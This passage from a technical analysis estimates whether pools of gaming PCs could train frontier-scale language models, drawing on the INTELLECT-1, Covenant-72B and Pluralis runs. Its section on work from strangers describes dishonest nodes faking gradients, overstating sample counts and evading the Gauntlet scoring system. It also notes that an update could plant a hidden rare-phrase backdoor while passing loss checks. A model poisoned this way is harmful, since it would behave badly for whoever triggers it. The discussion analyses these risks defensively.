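Longer steps could also help newcomers avoid the problem, because Pluralis's software lets a node skip both phases if its copy of the stage is at most three steps old. For a stage with 1.5 billion parameters, the weights and Adam's averages take up 18 GB, which a PC can download in 12 minutes at 200 megabits per second. With 15-minute steps, a newcomer could therefore start work almost immediately if it could always get a current copy. Another home PC would need 40 minutes to upload 18 GB at 60 megabits per second, so the pool would need cloud storage and fast machines to keep the copies current. A stage with 14 billion parameters would take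 almost two hours to download.

### Using a PC that is free only at night

DeDLOC lets part-time machines contribute to training. Each node adds up gradients at its own pace until the pool has processed a full batch. The nodes then exchange gradients and update the weights together, and a node that missed a step downloads the current state from another.

Diskin and colleagues tested this with eight GPUs that worked for eight hours and then switched off for eight, alongside 16 permanent GPUs on connections of 50 to 200 megabits per second. Training stayed stable and ran at 74% of the speed that the 16 permanent GPUs reached with datacenter connections. However, the model was ALBERT-large, which has only about 17 million parameters. The 289-billion-parameter model is 17,000 times larger. ALBERT-large's weights and optimizer values take up about 0.2 GB, so a GPU can join in less than a minute.

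The developer could apply the same idea to a large model by keeping the optimizer on permanent machines. A temporary GPU would hold only the 16-bit weights of its stage, calculate gradients and send them back before disconnecting. For a 1.5-billion-parameter stage, downloading the weights would take two minutes at 200 megabits per second, and uploading 4-bit gradients would take 100 seconds at 60 megabits per second. With 15-minute steps, a PC lent for eight hours overnight could do useful work for most of that time.

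However, the permanent machines would have to send every visitor 3 GB of new weights after each update. Serving 29,000 cards every 15 minutes would take almost 800 gigabits per second. Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge*, propose a related design, in which a central server keeps the official copy of the weights and participants download it, train locally and send back their changes. They tested it on models of up to about 1 billion parameters across several universities. They consider mixed hardware and unreliable networks unsolved problems at the scale that broad participation would require, and list changing membership among the open questions.

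Diskin and colleagues recorded how long volunteers kept their devices running in an eight-day run, in which 40 people used 91 devices to train a Bengali language model. Most devices took part only now and then. The median GPU time was about a day and a half, or 19% of the run for someone with a single GPU. For most of the run, between 15 and 35 devices were active, depending on the local time. But the volunteers had instructions for using free cloud services as well as their own computers, so these figures don't describe gaming PCs specifically.

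The average stay of three and a half days in the Pluralis-8B run is no better a guide to how long gaming PCs would stay, because the median contributor's machine had 504 GB of main memory and was probably a server or workstation. Neither run tested whether people would leave a hot, noisy gaming PC running overnight for months.

Part-time owners also make it harder to keep the stages balanced. Suppose 88,000 owners each lend a card for a third of the day, at times independent of one another. Each of the 193 stages would then have about 152 cards online on average, but the weakest stage would typically have about 18% fewer and slow down the whole pipeline by that much. Owners in the same region tend to sleep at the same time, which would make the number of cards online vary more. The developer could move cards between stages, but each card would have to download its new stage before it could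 help.

### Work from strangers

Some participants will send wrong results because their hardware is faulty or because they want a reward without doing the work. Snewin gives the example of a node that sends random numbers, which take much less computation to produce than real gradients.

Pluralis tries to keep such nodes out. Its admission service checks each node's hardware and connection, identifies the account behind it and verifies that it runs unmodified software. Admitted nodes receive a short-lived signed pass, so the operator can exclude a node by refusing to renew its pass. Snewin calls the software check used in Node0 a weak form of verification.

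In the Pluralis-8B run, nodes also reported how many samples they had processed, and those with higher counts got more weight in the averages. An owner who got past the software check could therefore gain influence by overstating the count.

A different approach is to judge the updates themselves. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, present a scoring system called Gauntlet, which pays participants in cryptocurrency according to how useful their updates are. A validator, a machine that checks the others' work, does the following in each round:

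1. It checks whether updates arrived on time and in the right format, and whether the sender's weights were up to date. Each failed check cuts the participant's score by a quarter.
2. It picks a few participants at random and measures how much each one's update reduces the model's loss on random text.
3. It ranks these participants against one another and updates a long-term rating, because raw scores vary too much from round to round.
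4. It repeats the measurement on text that it had assigned to each participant. An honest update should help more with this text than with random text, while a copy of someone else's update should not.
5. It selects the participants with the highest overall scores, and everyone applies the average of their updates.

The measurement in the second step is

score = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

where L is the loss, θ the current weights, D the text, Δ the update and β a small step size. A positive score means that the update improved the model.

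Gauntlet also limits how much damage any one participant can do. In a run with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, Lidin and colleagues averaged 15 updates per round after scaling them to the same size, so an attacker couldn't dominate the average by sending very large values. The Covenant-72B run used a similar limit. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates each round, but only 16.9 had theirs included. Lidin and colleagues deliberately kept spare participants to quickly replace anyone who left. At the same ratio, a pool that needs 29,000 working cards would have to recruit about 42,000.

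Gauntlet has been tested more on cooperative or mildly faulty participants than on determined attackers. In controlled simulations, it correctly gave a higher rating to a participant that trained on twice as much text and a lower rating to one that was three steps behind. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could escape detection or do damage with a single bad update before its rating falls. Measuring loss on ordinary text also wouldn't reveal an update that improves the model in general but trains it to behave badly in response to a rare phrase.

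Validators would struggle to check thousands of participants. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, they scored five participants per round. If the copies in the 10^25 run exchanged updates every 30 steps, there would be about 320 rounds in 100 days. At five scores per round, validators would give about 1,600 scores across 29,000 cards, so most cards would never be scored. Validators could score more cards, but each score requires running the whole 289-billion-parameter model.

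Gauntlet also works best when everyone starts each round with the same weights, but the replicas in Pluralis's method always differ. Lidin and colleagues let participants' weights differ in an earlier version of Gauntlet and could no longer tell whether a poor score came from a bad update or from the difference in weights.

A pipeline creates another weakness because Gauntlet checks only weight updates, not the activations and gradients that pass between cards. If 1% of cards were dishonest and the coordinating machines chose cards at random, 86% of sequences would pass through at least one dishonest card in a 193-stage pipeline. The pool could run every calculation on two cards and compare the answers, but it would then need 58,000 cards instead of 29,000. The comparison would also have to allow for small rounding differences between card models, and a careful attacker could keep errors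 small enough to pass.

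## What INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B show

Two completed runs can be used to check the estimate at a larger scale than laboratory experiments. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, in October and November 2024. Covenant AI, a company that organized training on the Bittensor cryptocurrency network, announced the much larger Covenant-72B on 10 March 2026, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). Both teams connected their nodes over the internet, but every node was a server with at least eight datacenter GPUs, not a gaming PC.

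| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72.7 billion |
| Tokens | 1 trillion | about 1.1 trillion |
| Training compute | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Nodes at a time | 4 to 14 | 16.9 on average, at most 20 |
| Hardware per node | 8 H100s | at least 8 B200s |
| Who could join | approved sponsors | anyone with the hardware |
| Work between synchronizations | 100 steps, 38 minutes | 30 steps, 20 minutes |
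| Reported compute utilization | 83% to 96% | 94.5% |
| Same compute on RTX 4090s at 24% MFU | 17,500 card-days | 140,000 card-days |
| Fraction of 10^25 FLOP | 1/167 | 1/21 |
| Fraction of 10^26 FLOP | 1/1,667 | 1/208 |

By the formula for cards and days, 175 RTX 4090s could do INTELLECT-1's arithmetic in 100 days, and 1,400 could do Covenant-72B's.

### INTELLECT-1 on three continents

Jaghouar and colleagues started with four servers and increased to 14, in up to eight datacenters in North America, Europe and Asia. Thirty sponsors, including companies such as Hugging Face, provided the servers. The servers synchronized their copies of the model with DiLoCo every 100 steps.

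The connections between servers ran at 0.5 to 4 gigabits per second, and a fast one could suddenly slow down for no apparent reason. The servers passed their data around a ring, so the slowest link delayed all of them. The software therefore kept measuring the links and reordered the ring to make its slowest link as fast as possible. Even so, some worldwide exchanges took twice as long as the median.

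The first four rows of the table are measurements. The last is a calculation for a typical home connection.

| Location of nodes | Time per synchronization | Compute utilization | MFU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No synchronization | none | 100% | 43.3% |
| United States | 103 seconds | 95.7% | 41.4% |
| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 85.6% | 37.1% |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 469 seconds | 83.0% | 36.0% |
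| Homes uploading at 60 Mb/s | 44 minutes | 46% | 20% |

With 8-bit numbers, each node sends about 160 gigabits around the ring, which takes 44 minutes at 60 megabits per second, the typical home upload speed. By the same calculation, the servers exchanged data at about 1.6 gigabits per second within the United States and 340 megabits per second worldwide. The worldwide run still spent 17% of its time waiting, at almost six times the typical home upload speed.

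### Twelve days unaccounted for

Compute utilization counts only the time that nodes lose to synchronization, so it overstates how much of the run was spent computing. The final phase of training began at step 74,700, around 80% of the way through, so the whole run took roughly 93,000 steps. At 38 minutes per 100 steps, that is about 25 days of computing. The 930 or so synchronizations add between one and five days, depending on where the servers were. But the run lasted 42 days, so at least 12 days went to neither computing nor synchronization.

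The pauses for new servers explain only a few hours. The team also lost work when it went back to a checkpoint, and it had network trouble in the first few days. Interruptions like these probably account for much of the rest.

Over the whole run, the servers computed about 59% of the time at 43.3% of their rated speed, for an average of about 25% of rated speed. The first estimate assumed almost the same average, 24%, for gaming cards. Planning the run with the best reported MFU, 41.4%, would have underestimated its duration by about 40%.

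### INTELLECT-1's rounds on gaming cards

How much the 44-minute upload matters depends on the time between uploads, which depends on how a pool divides the work. On paper, 48 RTX 4090s match one server with eight H100s. A single 4090 doing a server's share of a round would need 30 hours, so the upload would hardly matter.

But the run would also take 48 times as long, so finishing on time would require 48 cards for each server. If each card still did a full server's share, the average batch would grow from about 11 million tokens to more than 500 million, and most of that text would be wasted. If the 48 cards split one server's share, a round would again take 38 minutes, and each card would then wait 44 minutes for its upload.

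Training for 500 steps between exchanges would raise compute utilization from 46% to 81%, but the copies would drift further apart. The pool would also have several hundred copies instead of 14, far more than any DiLoCo experiment has tested.

Memory is an obstacle even at this size. The training state of a 10-billion-parameter model takes up 160 GB. Eight H100s have 640 GB in total, whereas an RTX 4090 has 24 GB. With software like LLMQ, a single card could train the model by keeping nearly 80 GB in the PC's main memory, but DiLoCo's shared weights and momentum would require additional memory. Jaghouar and colleagues kept these in main memory too, but most gaming PCs have much less of it than servers do.

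### Covenant-72B and its open membership

Covenant-72B has seven times as many parameters as INTELLECT-1 and took eight times as much compute to train. Lidin and colleagues let anyone join without approval and paid participants in cryptocurrency through Gauntlet. At least 70 different participants contributed during the run.

Covenant AI's progress report, *Checkpoint-One*, gives 12 September as the launch date. The final model came from round 6,190. At just over 21 minutes each, the rounds took about 91 days of the six months between launch and announcement.

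Open membership made the Covenant-72B run harder to plan. Developers usually lower the learning rate on a fixed schedule that ends when the training text runs out. Fewer participants joined than the team expected, so each step covered less text and the run needed more steps. The team therefore held the learning rate flat for 13,500 steps in the middle of the run. Prime Intellect had avoided this problem with INTELLECT-1 by keeping the learning rate constant until the last fifth of the run, which let it decide later how much text to use.

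The model's size also sometimes caused the machines that scored participants to run out of memory. The main scoring machine stored the checkpoints that participants needed to resynchronize, so when it failed, they could fall out of sync.

The reported total of 1.1 trillion tokens is an estimate, because participants sent only pseudo-gradients and Covenant AI could not see exactly how much text each had processed. Multiplying the number of rounds by the average number of contributors and their intended batch size gives 1.23 trillion, about 12% more. Covenant AI says it adjusts its estimates downward for failed uploads, which may explain the difference.

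The 94.5% compute utilization measures how much of the time the GPUs were busy, not how fast they worked. In each 20-minute window, a participant was supposed to process 11.8 million tokens, which takes 5.1 × 10^18 FLOP. Eight B200s doing this reach 24% of their rated BF16 speed (their MFU), or 22.5% if the 70 seconds of communication are included. The true figure is lower for participants who used more than eight GPUs and higher for those who improved the software and processed extra text. Using 94.5% instead of the MFU in the formula for cards and days would put the result off by a factor of about four.

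### Seventy seconds for 40 gigabytes

The utilization figure depends on the reported 70 seconds of communication per round. That is far too short to download 19 messages of 2 gigabytes each at 500 megabits per second. It is also too short for the uploads, since a single message takes 145 seconds at the upload limit of 110 megabits per second that Lidin and colleagues give.

The 70-second figure apparently comes from a test before the run. *Communication Efficient LLM Pre-training with SparseLoCo* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025), another version of the SparseLoCo paper, describes measuring this time for a 70-billion-parameter model with 20 participants, where the "test node" never went above 500 megabits per second down and 110 up. The limit is therefore the highest speed the team saw on one machine, not a cap on the participants' connections. Templar AI, as Covenant AI was then called,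 had published the 70-second figure on the forum Hacker News by 2 September 2025, ten days before the launch.

This explains where the limit came from but doesn't remove the contradiction. Stronger compression during the test would not have been enough, because the downloads would still take almost four minutes at the paper's strongest setting, which sends one value in 128. Cloudflare, which stored the messages, has fast servers, but each node still has to download every message through its own connection. The team's figure of 12 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter model has the same problem, since downloading from 14 other nodes would take 19 seconds even at the strongest setting.

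The most likely explanation is still that someone confused megabits with megabytes. If so, the downloads would take a little over a minute with the average number of contributors, and the upload 18 seconds. The 70-second time is probably right and the network speed wrong, because Covenant AI's progress report also gave a communication overhead of 6%, and 70 seconds is about 6% of a 20-minute window. But the 6% figure could come from the same test.

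If this is right, Covenant-72B ran on connections of around 4 gigabits per second, like the best ones in INTELLECT-1. The next table shows what its compute utilization would be on slower connections if participants uploaded their own message before downloading the others.

| Connection | Upload | Downloads from 19 others | Compute utilization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As reported | 70 seconds in total | | 94.5% |
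| 500 Mb/s down, 110 Mb/s up | 2.4 minutes | 10 minutes | 62% |
| 500 Mb/s down, 60 Mb/s up | 4.4 minutes | 10 minutes | 58% |
| 200 Mb/s down, 60 Mb/s up | 4.4 minutes | 25 minutes | 40% |

These are respectable results for home connections. SparseLoCo's compression works, and a home server with eight B200s could have taken part at roughly half speed. But the run does not show that 94.5% is possible at 500 megabits per second.

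### How good the resulting models are

A pool could complete the planned number of operations and still produce a poor model, so benchmark results matter as much as speed. Lidin and colleagues ran the same seven multiple-choice tests on their own model, two other models trained over the internet and three trained in datacenters. In the table, MMLU tests knowledge of academic and professional subjects, HellaSwag tests the ability to pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions. The averages and compute figures are calculated from their data.

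| Model | Trained | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge | Average of seven |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Datacenter | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6 | 84.3 | 57.4 | 71.3 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1 | 80.6 | 56.8 | 69.6 |
| K2 (65 billion) | Datacenter | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5 | 82.9 | 53.8 | 69.3 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Datacenter | 8.4 × 10^22 | 41.7 | 76.2 | 45.1 | 61.3 |
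| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 6.0 × 10^22 | 32.7 | 70.3 | 44.8 | 57.7 |
| Consilience-40B | Internet | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2 | 63.7 | 31.1 | 49.0 |

Covenant-72B does about as well as LLM360's open model K2 on slightly less compute, and comes close to Meta's LLaMA-2-70B on little more than half the compute. Lidin and colleagues warn that the comparison isn't fully controlled, because the models differ in training text, tokenizers, recipes and number of tokens. LLaMA 2 dates from 2023, and developers have since become much better at selecting training text. A datacenter run on Covenant-72B's text might have scored higher than K2 or LLaMA-2-70B.

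The lead on MMLU deserves particular caution because it appeared only in the last phase of training. Before that phase, Covenant-72B scored 62.5, below both K2 and LLaMA-2-70B. It gained 4.6 points from a final 14 billion tokens of higher-quality text, more than a quarter of which was instructions and answers. The average over all seven tests rose only from 69.1 to 69.6.

Covenant AI then trained the model further offline as a chat assistant, with mixed results. The chat version scored 26.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 19.1% for K2's chat version and 10.7% for LLaMA 2's. On GSM8K, a set of simpler word problems, it scored 63.9%, well below K2's 79.0%. In *ImportAI 449*, Clark (2026) describes Covenant-72B as a model people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024 but which looks a bit old-fashioned in 2026.

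INTELLECT-1 compares less well. Jaghouar and colleagues compared it with Meta's first LLaMA models, which were also trained on 1 trillion tokens. With more examples in the prompt than were used for the scores in the table, INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5 on MMLU and 72.3 on HellaSwag. LLaMA-13B, which took only 30% more compute, scored 46.9 and 81.1. LLaMA-7B, which took 30% less, scored 35.1 and 78.2. Jaghouar and colleagues consider their results strong evidence that DiLoCo works at 10 billion parameters. The results show that DiLoCo can produce a working model of that size, but not that the model is as good as one trained in a datacenter would have been.

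Neither team trained the same model on the same text in a datacenter, so nobody knows how much worse the infrequent exchanges made the models. In the closest controlled test, which was much smaller, Sarfi and colleagues trained a 512-million-parameter model with 16 replicas that sent one value in 64, as Covenant-72B's participants did. Its loss was 2.69 with ordinary training, 2.76 with 15 steps between exchanges, and 2.92 with 50. Covenant-72B used 30 steps. An ordinarily trained model about a third of the size reached 2.91, slightly better than the larger model with 50 steps between exchanges. The increase in loss shrinks as models grow, so it was probably much smaller at 72 billion parameters, but that estimate extrapolates from models of at most 2 billion.

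### Consilience-40B, a weaker result

Consilience-40B shows that a lot of pooled compute doesn't guarantee a good model. It was trained on Psyche, a network set up by Nous Research that only approved participants could join. Training its 40 billion parameters on 1.2 trillion tokens took almost five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, yet the model scored lower on all seven tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, it did no better than guessing.

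The training method may partly explain the weak scores. Psyche used DeMo, which sends a heavily compressed update after every step instead of training for many steps between exchanges. In Sarfi and colleagues' tests at 512 million parameters, DeMo had a loss of 2.83, compared with 2.76 for DiLoCo. That gap is too small to explain them alone. The training text also included a multilingual collection and a large amount of code, which help little on English multiple-choice questions.

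The scores come from a rival team, which tested the Consilience-40B checkpoint from Psyche's first run and described the project as still in progress. The team had to use different testing software for this model because the usual package didn't support its design. Consilience-40B is therefore poor evidence against pooled training in general, but it is a reason to judge a run by the model it produces and not only by its FLOP.

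### What servers had that gaming PCs lack

Some of this experience applies directly to gaming cards. Both runs continued for weeks while nodes came and went, and rare exchanges of compressed updates were enough to train a model of 72 billion parameters to a useful standard. Covenant AI also used work from strangers, which a pool of home PCs would have to do.

Consumer machines don't match the memory and internal links of these nodes. Covenant-72B's training state takes up about 1.2 terabytes. A server with eight B200s has 1.4 terabytes of GPU memory, but Lidin and colleagues still had to move data in and out of main memory between the two phases of each round. They divided the training state among the eight GPUs using fully sharded data parallelism. Each GPU keeps an eighth of every layer and collects the rest from the other GPUs just before it needs the layer.

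Together, 49 RTX 4090s have enough memory for the same training state. But if they shared it in this way, each card would have to send more than 400 GB in every training step, counting the weights for the forward and backward passes and the gradients. That would take almost 16 hours at 60 megabits per second, while the servers completed a step in 40 seconds. Gaming PCs would therefore have to use a pipeline, which neither INTELLECT-1 nor Covenant-72B used between nodes.

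Cruz makes a similar criticism of both runs in *Orion-100B*. Cruz works at Macrocosmos, a company that trains models by pipeline, and estimates that renting a Covenant-class server costs about $50 per hour. On this view, almost no one can actually join a run that is nominally open to anyone. Macrocosmos competes with Covenant AI, but Covenant AI seems to agree that the hardware requirement is a problem, since its progress report listed lowering the requirement among its research aims. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (Obeidi, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) then studied how to combine SparseLoCo with a compressed pipeline so that only some participants need to hold a whole model.

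The other big difference is the small number of nodes. A run with 17 or 20 copies is close to the range that controlled experiments cover, but the pool for 10^25 FLOP would have about 150. Each of those copies would depend on 193 homes, rather than on a single participant as in these two runs.

### The distance to 10^25

At the rate Covenant-72B achieved, its pool would need more than five years to reach 10^25 FLOP and more than 50 years to reach 10^26. To reach 10^25 in 100 days, it would need about 285 participants with eight B200s each, or 2,280 GPUs. Reaching 10^26 in the same time would take ten times as many GPUs.

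Adding participants would not work with the same software. With 285 participants and the same 72-billion-parameter model, every node would have to download 565 gigabytes per round. Even at the 4.3 gigabits per second needed to fetch Covenant-72B's messages in 70 seconds, the download would take more than 17 minutes, nearly as long as the computing.

No completed internet run larger than Covenant-72B was publicly known by early December 2026. Some projects have claimed more parameters, but the size of a run also depends on how much text the model is trained on. In June 2026, Macrocosmos trained Orion-100B, a 100-billion-parameter model, on 48 older-generation A100 GPUs. It stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost. The run used 6.6 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1/730 of Covenant-72B's compute, and about 1/1,800 of the text that the rule of 20 tokens per parameter calls for.

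Orion-100B is still useful as a speed test of a pipeline over the internet. Each node had one GPU and held one of 16 stages, with three replicas of each stage. Cruz reports an average MFU of 30.8% during training, with activations compressed 64-fold. The nodes also spent about 18% of the time synchronizing weights, which lowers overall MFU to about 25%. But the GPUs had 80 GB of memory each and were in five American datacenters, and the nodes' median upload speed was 856 megabits per second, 14 times the typical home speed. The run also used too little text to show whether the compressed model learns as well as an ordinary one. Macrocosmos lists gaming cards as the last of four planned extensions, after mixed hardware, interruptible machines and untrusted participants.

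The company 0G promotes DiLoCoX, a training framework that it says it has demonstrated with 107 billion parameters. 0G itself distinguishes the framework from Covenant-72B, a working model that people can download. In April 2026, BlockEden.xyz described plans for a trillion-parameter run on the part of Bittensor where Covenant-72B was trained, but no finished model had appeared by early December.

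Covenant AI has left Bittensor. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'*, Covenant AI's founder accused one of the network's co-founders of trying to regain control over the project. Even if the participants in an open run are interchangeable, the run still depends on the particular small team that writes the software and keeps it going.

Jaghouar and colleagues are much more optimistic about growth. They note that Bitcoin's network grew from a few personal computers to more than 10 gigawatts in 12 years, and suggest that pooled AI training could one day exceed the capacity of any single company's facilities. This is a forecast from a company that promotes such training. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 and was announced 16 months after INTELLECT-1 ended. If that pace continued, internet runs would reach 10^25 FLOP in early 2028 and 10^26 in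 mid-2029. But two runs are weak evidence of a trend, and no larger run followed in the nine months after the announcement. The trend is also based on pools of rented and donated datacenter servers, which can grow without adding any consumer GPUs.

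## What the Pluralis runs on consumer cards show

INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B ran on servers that could each hold a whole model. Pluralis Research instead splits each model among machines that contribute a single GPU each, as a pool of gaming PCs would have to. The company has completed three such runs and lists their dates, token counts and aims. In the table, the compute for Node0-7.5B and Pluralis-13B is estimated at six operations per parameter per token, while the figure for Pluralis-8B is the company's own measurement.

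| | Node0-7.5B | Pluralis-8B | Pluralis-13B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date | September 2025 | 14 May to 23 June 2026 | September 2026 |
| Parameters | 7.5 billion | 8.6 billion | 13 billion |
| Tokens | 36.6 billion | 500 billion | 62.4 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | 5 | 58 | 5 |
| Training compute | 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP | 3.08 × 10^22 FLOP | 4.9 × 10^21 FLOP |
| Fraction of 10^25 FLOP | 1/6,100 | 1/325 | 1/2,050 |
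| Purpose | First public test of the method | Efficiency and stability | Test of new routing and coordination |

### Node0, open to almost any card

Node0 ran for just over three weeks and reached a loss of 2.75. Snewin counts more than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs and 303 active participants, many of whom had connections slower than 100 megabits per second. Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs, says in its setup guide *Pluralis Node0-7.5B* that a card needed only 16 GB of memory. The guide lists the A100 and H100 alongside the RTX 4090, so some participants may have used datacenter hardware.

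Most of these GPUs did very little. One RTX 4090 at 24% MFU could have done all the run's arithmetic in about 480 days. Divided among 1,700 GPUs, that averages about seven hours of RTX 4090 time each, even if Pluralis's own machines did none of the work. Only 78 participants contributed more than 10^18 FLOP, which would also take an RTX 4090 about seven hours at that utilization.

Averaging between replicas often failed during Node0. For the next run, Pluralis changed the averaging method and raised the entry requirements, so better software is only part of the reason Pluralis-8B went more smoothly.

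### Forty days of Pluralis-8B

Pluralis divided the model's 32 layers into seven stages. For the first 5,000 steps, it used only its own machines, eight per stage. It then opened the five middle stages to outsiders, up to 60 at a time. The places filled within two days and stayed full for the remaining five weeks, while machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. *Agora* reports 330 contributor nodes and acknowledges 176 operators.

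The pool settled at about 170,000 tokens per second and averaged 145,000, or 85% of that rate, over the full 40 days, including the slower start. INTELLECT-1 averaged only about 60% of its best rate. Constant turnover therefore slowed Pluralis-8B surprisingly little, which is probably the most encouraging result of the run.

We can learn less from the final model, because training stopped partway through the learning-rate schedule. Pluralis had set the learning rate to fall gradually over 154,900 steps, enough to cover the 1.3 trillion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, the collection of educational web text used for training. The run ended after 60,000 steps with a loss of 2.41, when the learning rate was still above 60% of its peak. Models usually improve noticeably as the learning rate approaches zero.

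### Where the time went

Pluralis measures efficiency in tokens processed per trillion FLOP of rated capacity. Pluralis-8B processed 4.2, about 63% as many as eight H100s did in the published benchmark Pluralis uses for comparison. The H100s trained Llama 3 8B at 40% MFU, or 6.74 tokens per trillion FLOP. A large datacenter cluster would probably be somewhat less efficient than the eight H100s, because its servers also have to exchange data with one another.

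The next table shows how each part of the pipeline performed between steps 20,000 and 30,000, when the run was fastest. Waiting and computing times are medians per batch.

| Stage | Machines | Rated trillion FLOP/s | Waiting | Computing | GPUs active | MFU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First, 6 layers | Pluralis only | 4,030 | 19 ms | 293 ms | 87% | 39% |
| Five middle stages, 4 layers each | Pluralis and contributors | 5,345 to 5,711 each | 128 to 150 ms | 255 to 306 ms | 42% to 50% | 19% to 22% |
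| Last, 6 layers | Pluralis only | 8,061 | 23 ms | 501 ms | 81% | 36% |
| Whole pool | | 39,749 | | | 54% | 24% |

While active, the GPUs in every stage ran at a similar share of their rated speed, so idle time explains most of the gap between the middle stages and the two ends.

Some of that idle time came from the network. The median wait for data in the middle stages was 139 milliseconds, compared with 276 milliseconds of computing. Fast cards on slow connections waited 1.5 to 1.9 times as long as they computed.

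The rest was partly deliberate, because Pluralis kept more cards than it needed in the middle stages so that the run wouldn't slow down when some left. The last stage was the slowest in this run and set the pace for the others, because it also has to score each of 128,256 possible next tokens.

Adding machines to the last stage would have raised the pool's speed. Pluralis decided against it because more replicas would have made the weights drift further apart, and it expected the resulting slower learning to outweigh the extra speed. The last stage had 16 replicas, whereas the pool for 10^25 FLOP would have about 150.

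Pluralis' *Memory & Communication* explains that active cards also reran each forward pass before the backward pass, because the software couldn't send its record of the calculation to the next machine. This adds about a third to the arithmetic, which MFU doesn't count. Without the rerun, MFU would rise from 24% to about 32% if the cards stayed equally busy. But they would have to store the results of each forward pass until the backward pass arrived, and small cards have little memory for that when many sequences are in progress.

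A card's rated speed was a poor guide to how much work it did. The L40S, a datacenter card that *Agora* rates at 362 trillion FLOP/s, processed 108 batches per minute on average, while the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card rated at 504 trillion, processed 95. Bandwidth above the required 200 megabits per second made no difference. Delay seemed to matter more, since nodes 60 to 80 milliseconds away processed about 40% fewer batches than those within 20 milliseconds. But about half of the nearby nodes had L40S cards and none of the distant ones did, so delay may not explain the whole difference.

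### How much of the work outsiders did

Pluralis ran the first and last stages, four machines in each middle stage, and all 745 coordinating machines, which passed data between the stages and needed no GPU. The eight machines in the first stage were rated at an average of 504 trillion FLOP/s, so they probably used RTX PRO 6000s. If Pluralis used the same card in the middle stages, it supplied about 56% of the pool's rated compute. In an early snapshot of Pluralis's dashboard, its share was 92%.

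Pluralis's share of the useful work was even larger. The first and last stages hold almost half of the model's parameters, so they did almost half of the arithmetic. In the middle stages, each contributor processed an average of about 80 batches per minute, nearly all of them single sequences, while each stage processed about 2,500 sequences per minute in total. At that rate, twelve contributors would have done about 38% of a stage's work, and Pluralis's four machines would have done the rest. By this estimate, contributors did about a fifth of the run's arithmetic. Dividing the work in proportion to rated speed instead gives them about a third.

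Gaming cards, the RTX 4090 and 5090, made up 55% of contributor nodes over the whole run. The L40S made up 22%, and two workstation cards, the RTX 6000 Ada and RTX PRO 6000, made up the remaining 23%. *Agora* describes the contributors' hardware as predominantly consumer GPUs, but it counts workstation cards as consumer models.

Contributors also moved away from the RTX 4090 as the run went on.

| Card | Share of contributors online in late May | Share in late June |
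| --- | --- | --- |
| RTX 4090 | 32% | 9% |
| RTX 5090 | 17% | 31% |
| L40S | 29% | 35% |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 17% | 23% |

With about 60 contributors online, these shares come to roughly 30 gaming cards in late May and 24 in late June. The late-May cards supplied about 13% of the pool's rated compute.

The 24% MFU in the first estimate is therefore an average over a pool in which most of the capacity came from faster cards, many of them on datacenter connections. At 80 sequences per minute, an average contributor delivered about 30 trillion useful FLOP/s, compared with the 40 trillion assumed for an RTX 4090 in the first estimate. The RTX 4090s probably delivered less than this average, because the L40S and RTX PRO 6000 delivered more. But the middle stages had spare capacity, so contributors could have done more if the last stage had been faster. Judging by the median computing time, they would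 have reached about 40 trillion without waiting. For gaming cards running this software, 24% looks closer to a best case than to what contributors achieved.

### Gaming cards in what were probably servers

Few gaming PCs could have joined. Pluralis's *Requirements* specifies 24 GB of graphics memory, 80 GB of main memory per GPU, a stable connection of 200 megabits per second and a delay below 80 milliseconds to the company's machines in North America. Machines on other continents almost always failed the delay test. Home users also had to configure their routers to let other participants connect.

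Most contributors far exceeded these minimums. The median machine had 504 GB of main memory, more than ordinary desktop motherboards accept, and a download speed of 703 megabits per second. This suggests that many of the RTX cards were in servers or workstations rather than gaming PCs, though the published figures don't separate home machines from rented ones.

Pluralis' *Agora Client*, a guide for new participants, explains how to rent an RTX 4090 on the GPU marketplace Vast.ai and warns that "a residential-grade uplink is not enough". People could still join from home, and Pluralis describes its runs as a mix of home GPUs, cloud machines and GPUs from marketplaces.

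In theory, a typical home connection could have carried the traffic. At the run's steady speed, a node in a middle stage had to send about 35 megabits per second of compressed activations and gradients. Every 20 steps, or about 16 minutes, it also had to send 181 megabytes of weights for averaging. With an upload speed of 60 megabits per second, sending the weights alongside the other traffic would take about a minute, well within the limit of two and a half minutes.

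Pluralis's tests show why it asked for more bandwidth. It simulated connections of 50, 100 and 200 megabits per second, using small stand-in models that generated the same traffic. At 200, fewer than 15% of averaging rounds were incomplete, and those still delivered nearly all the data. Incomplete rounds were more common at the lower speeds. The company also expected real connections to be less steady than simulated ones. Its later guide, *Running Agora*, reduces the minimum upload speed to 100 megabits per second, still more than a typical home connection offers.

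Far more people wanted to join than Pluralis had room for. It received requests from 612 internet addresses and admitted 208 of them at least once. Those admitted typically waited 5.8 hours. If all 612 addresses had contributed one card each, they would have supplied about 2% of the 29,000 cards needed for a 10^25 FLOP training run.

### A reference run with the same restrictions

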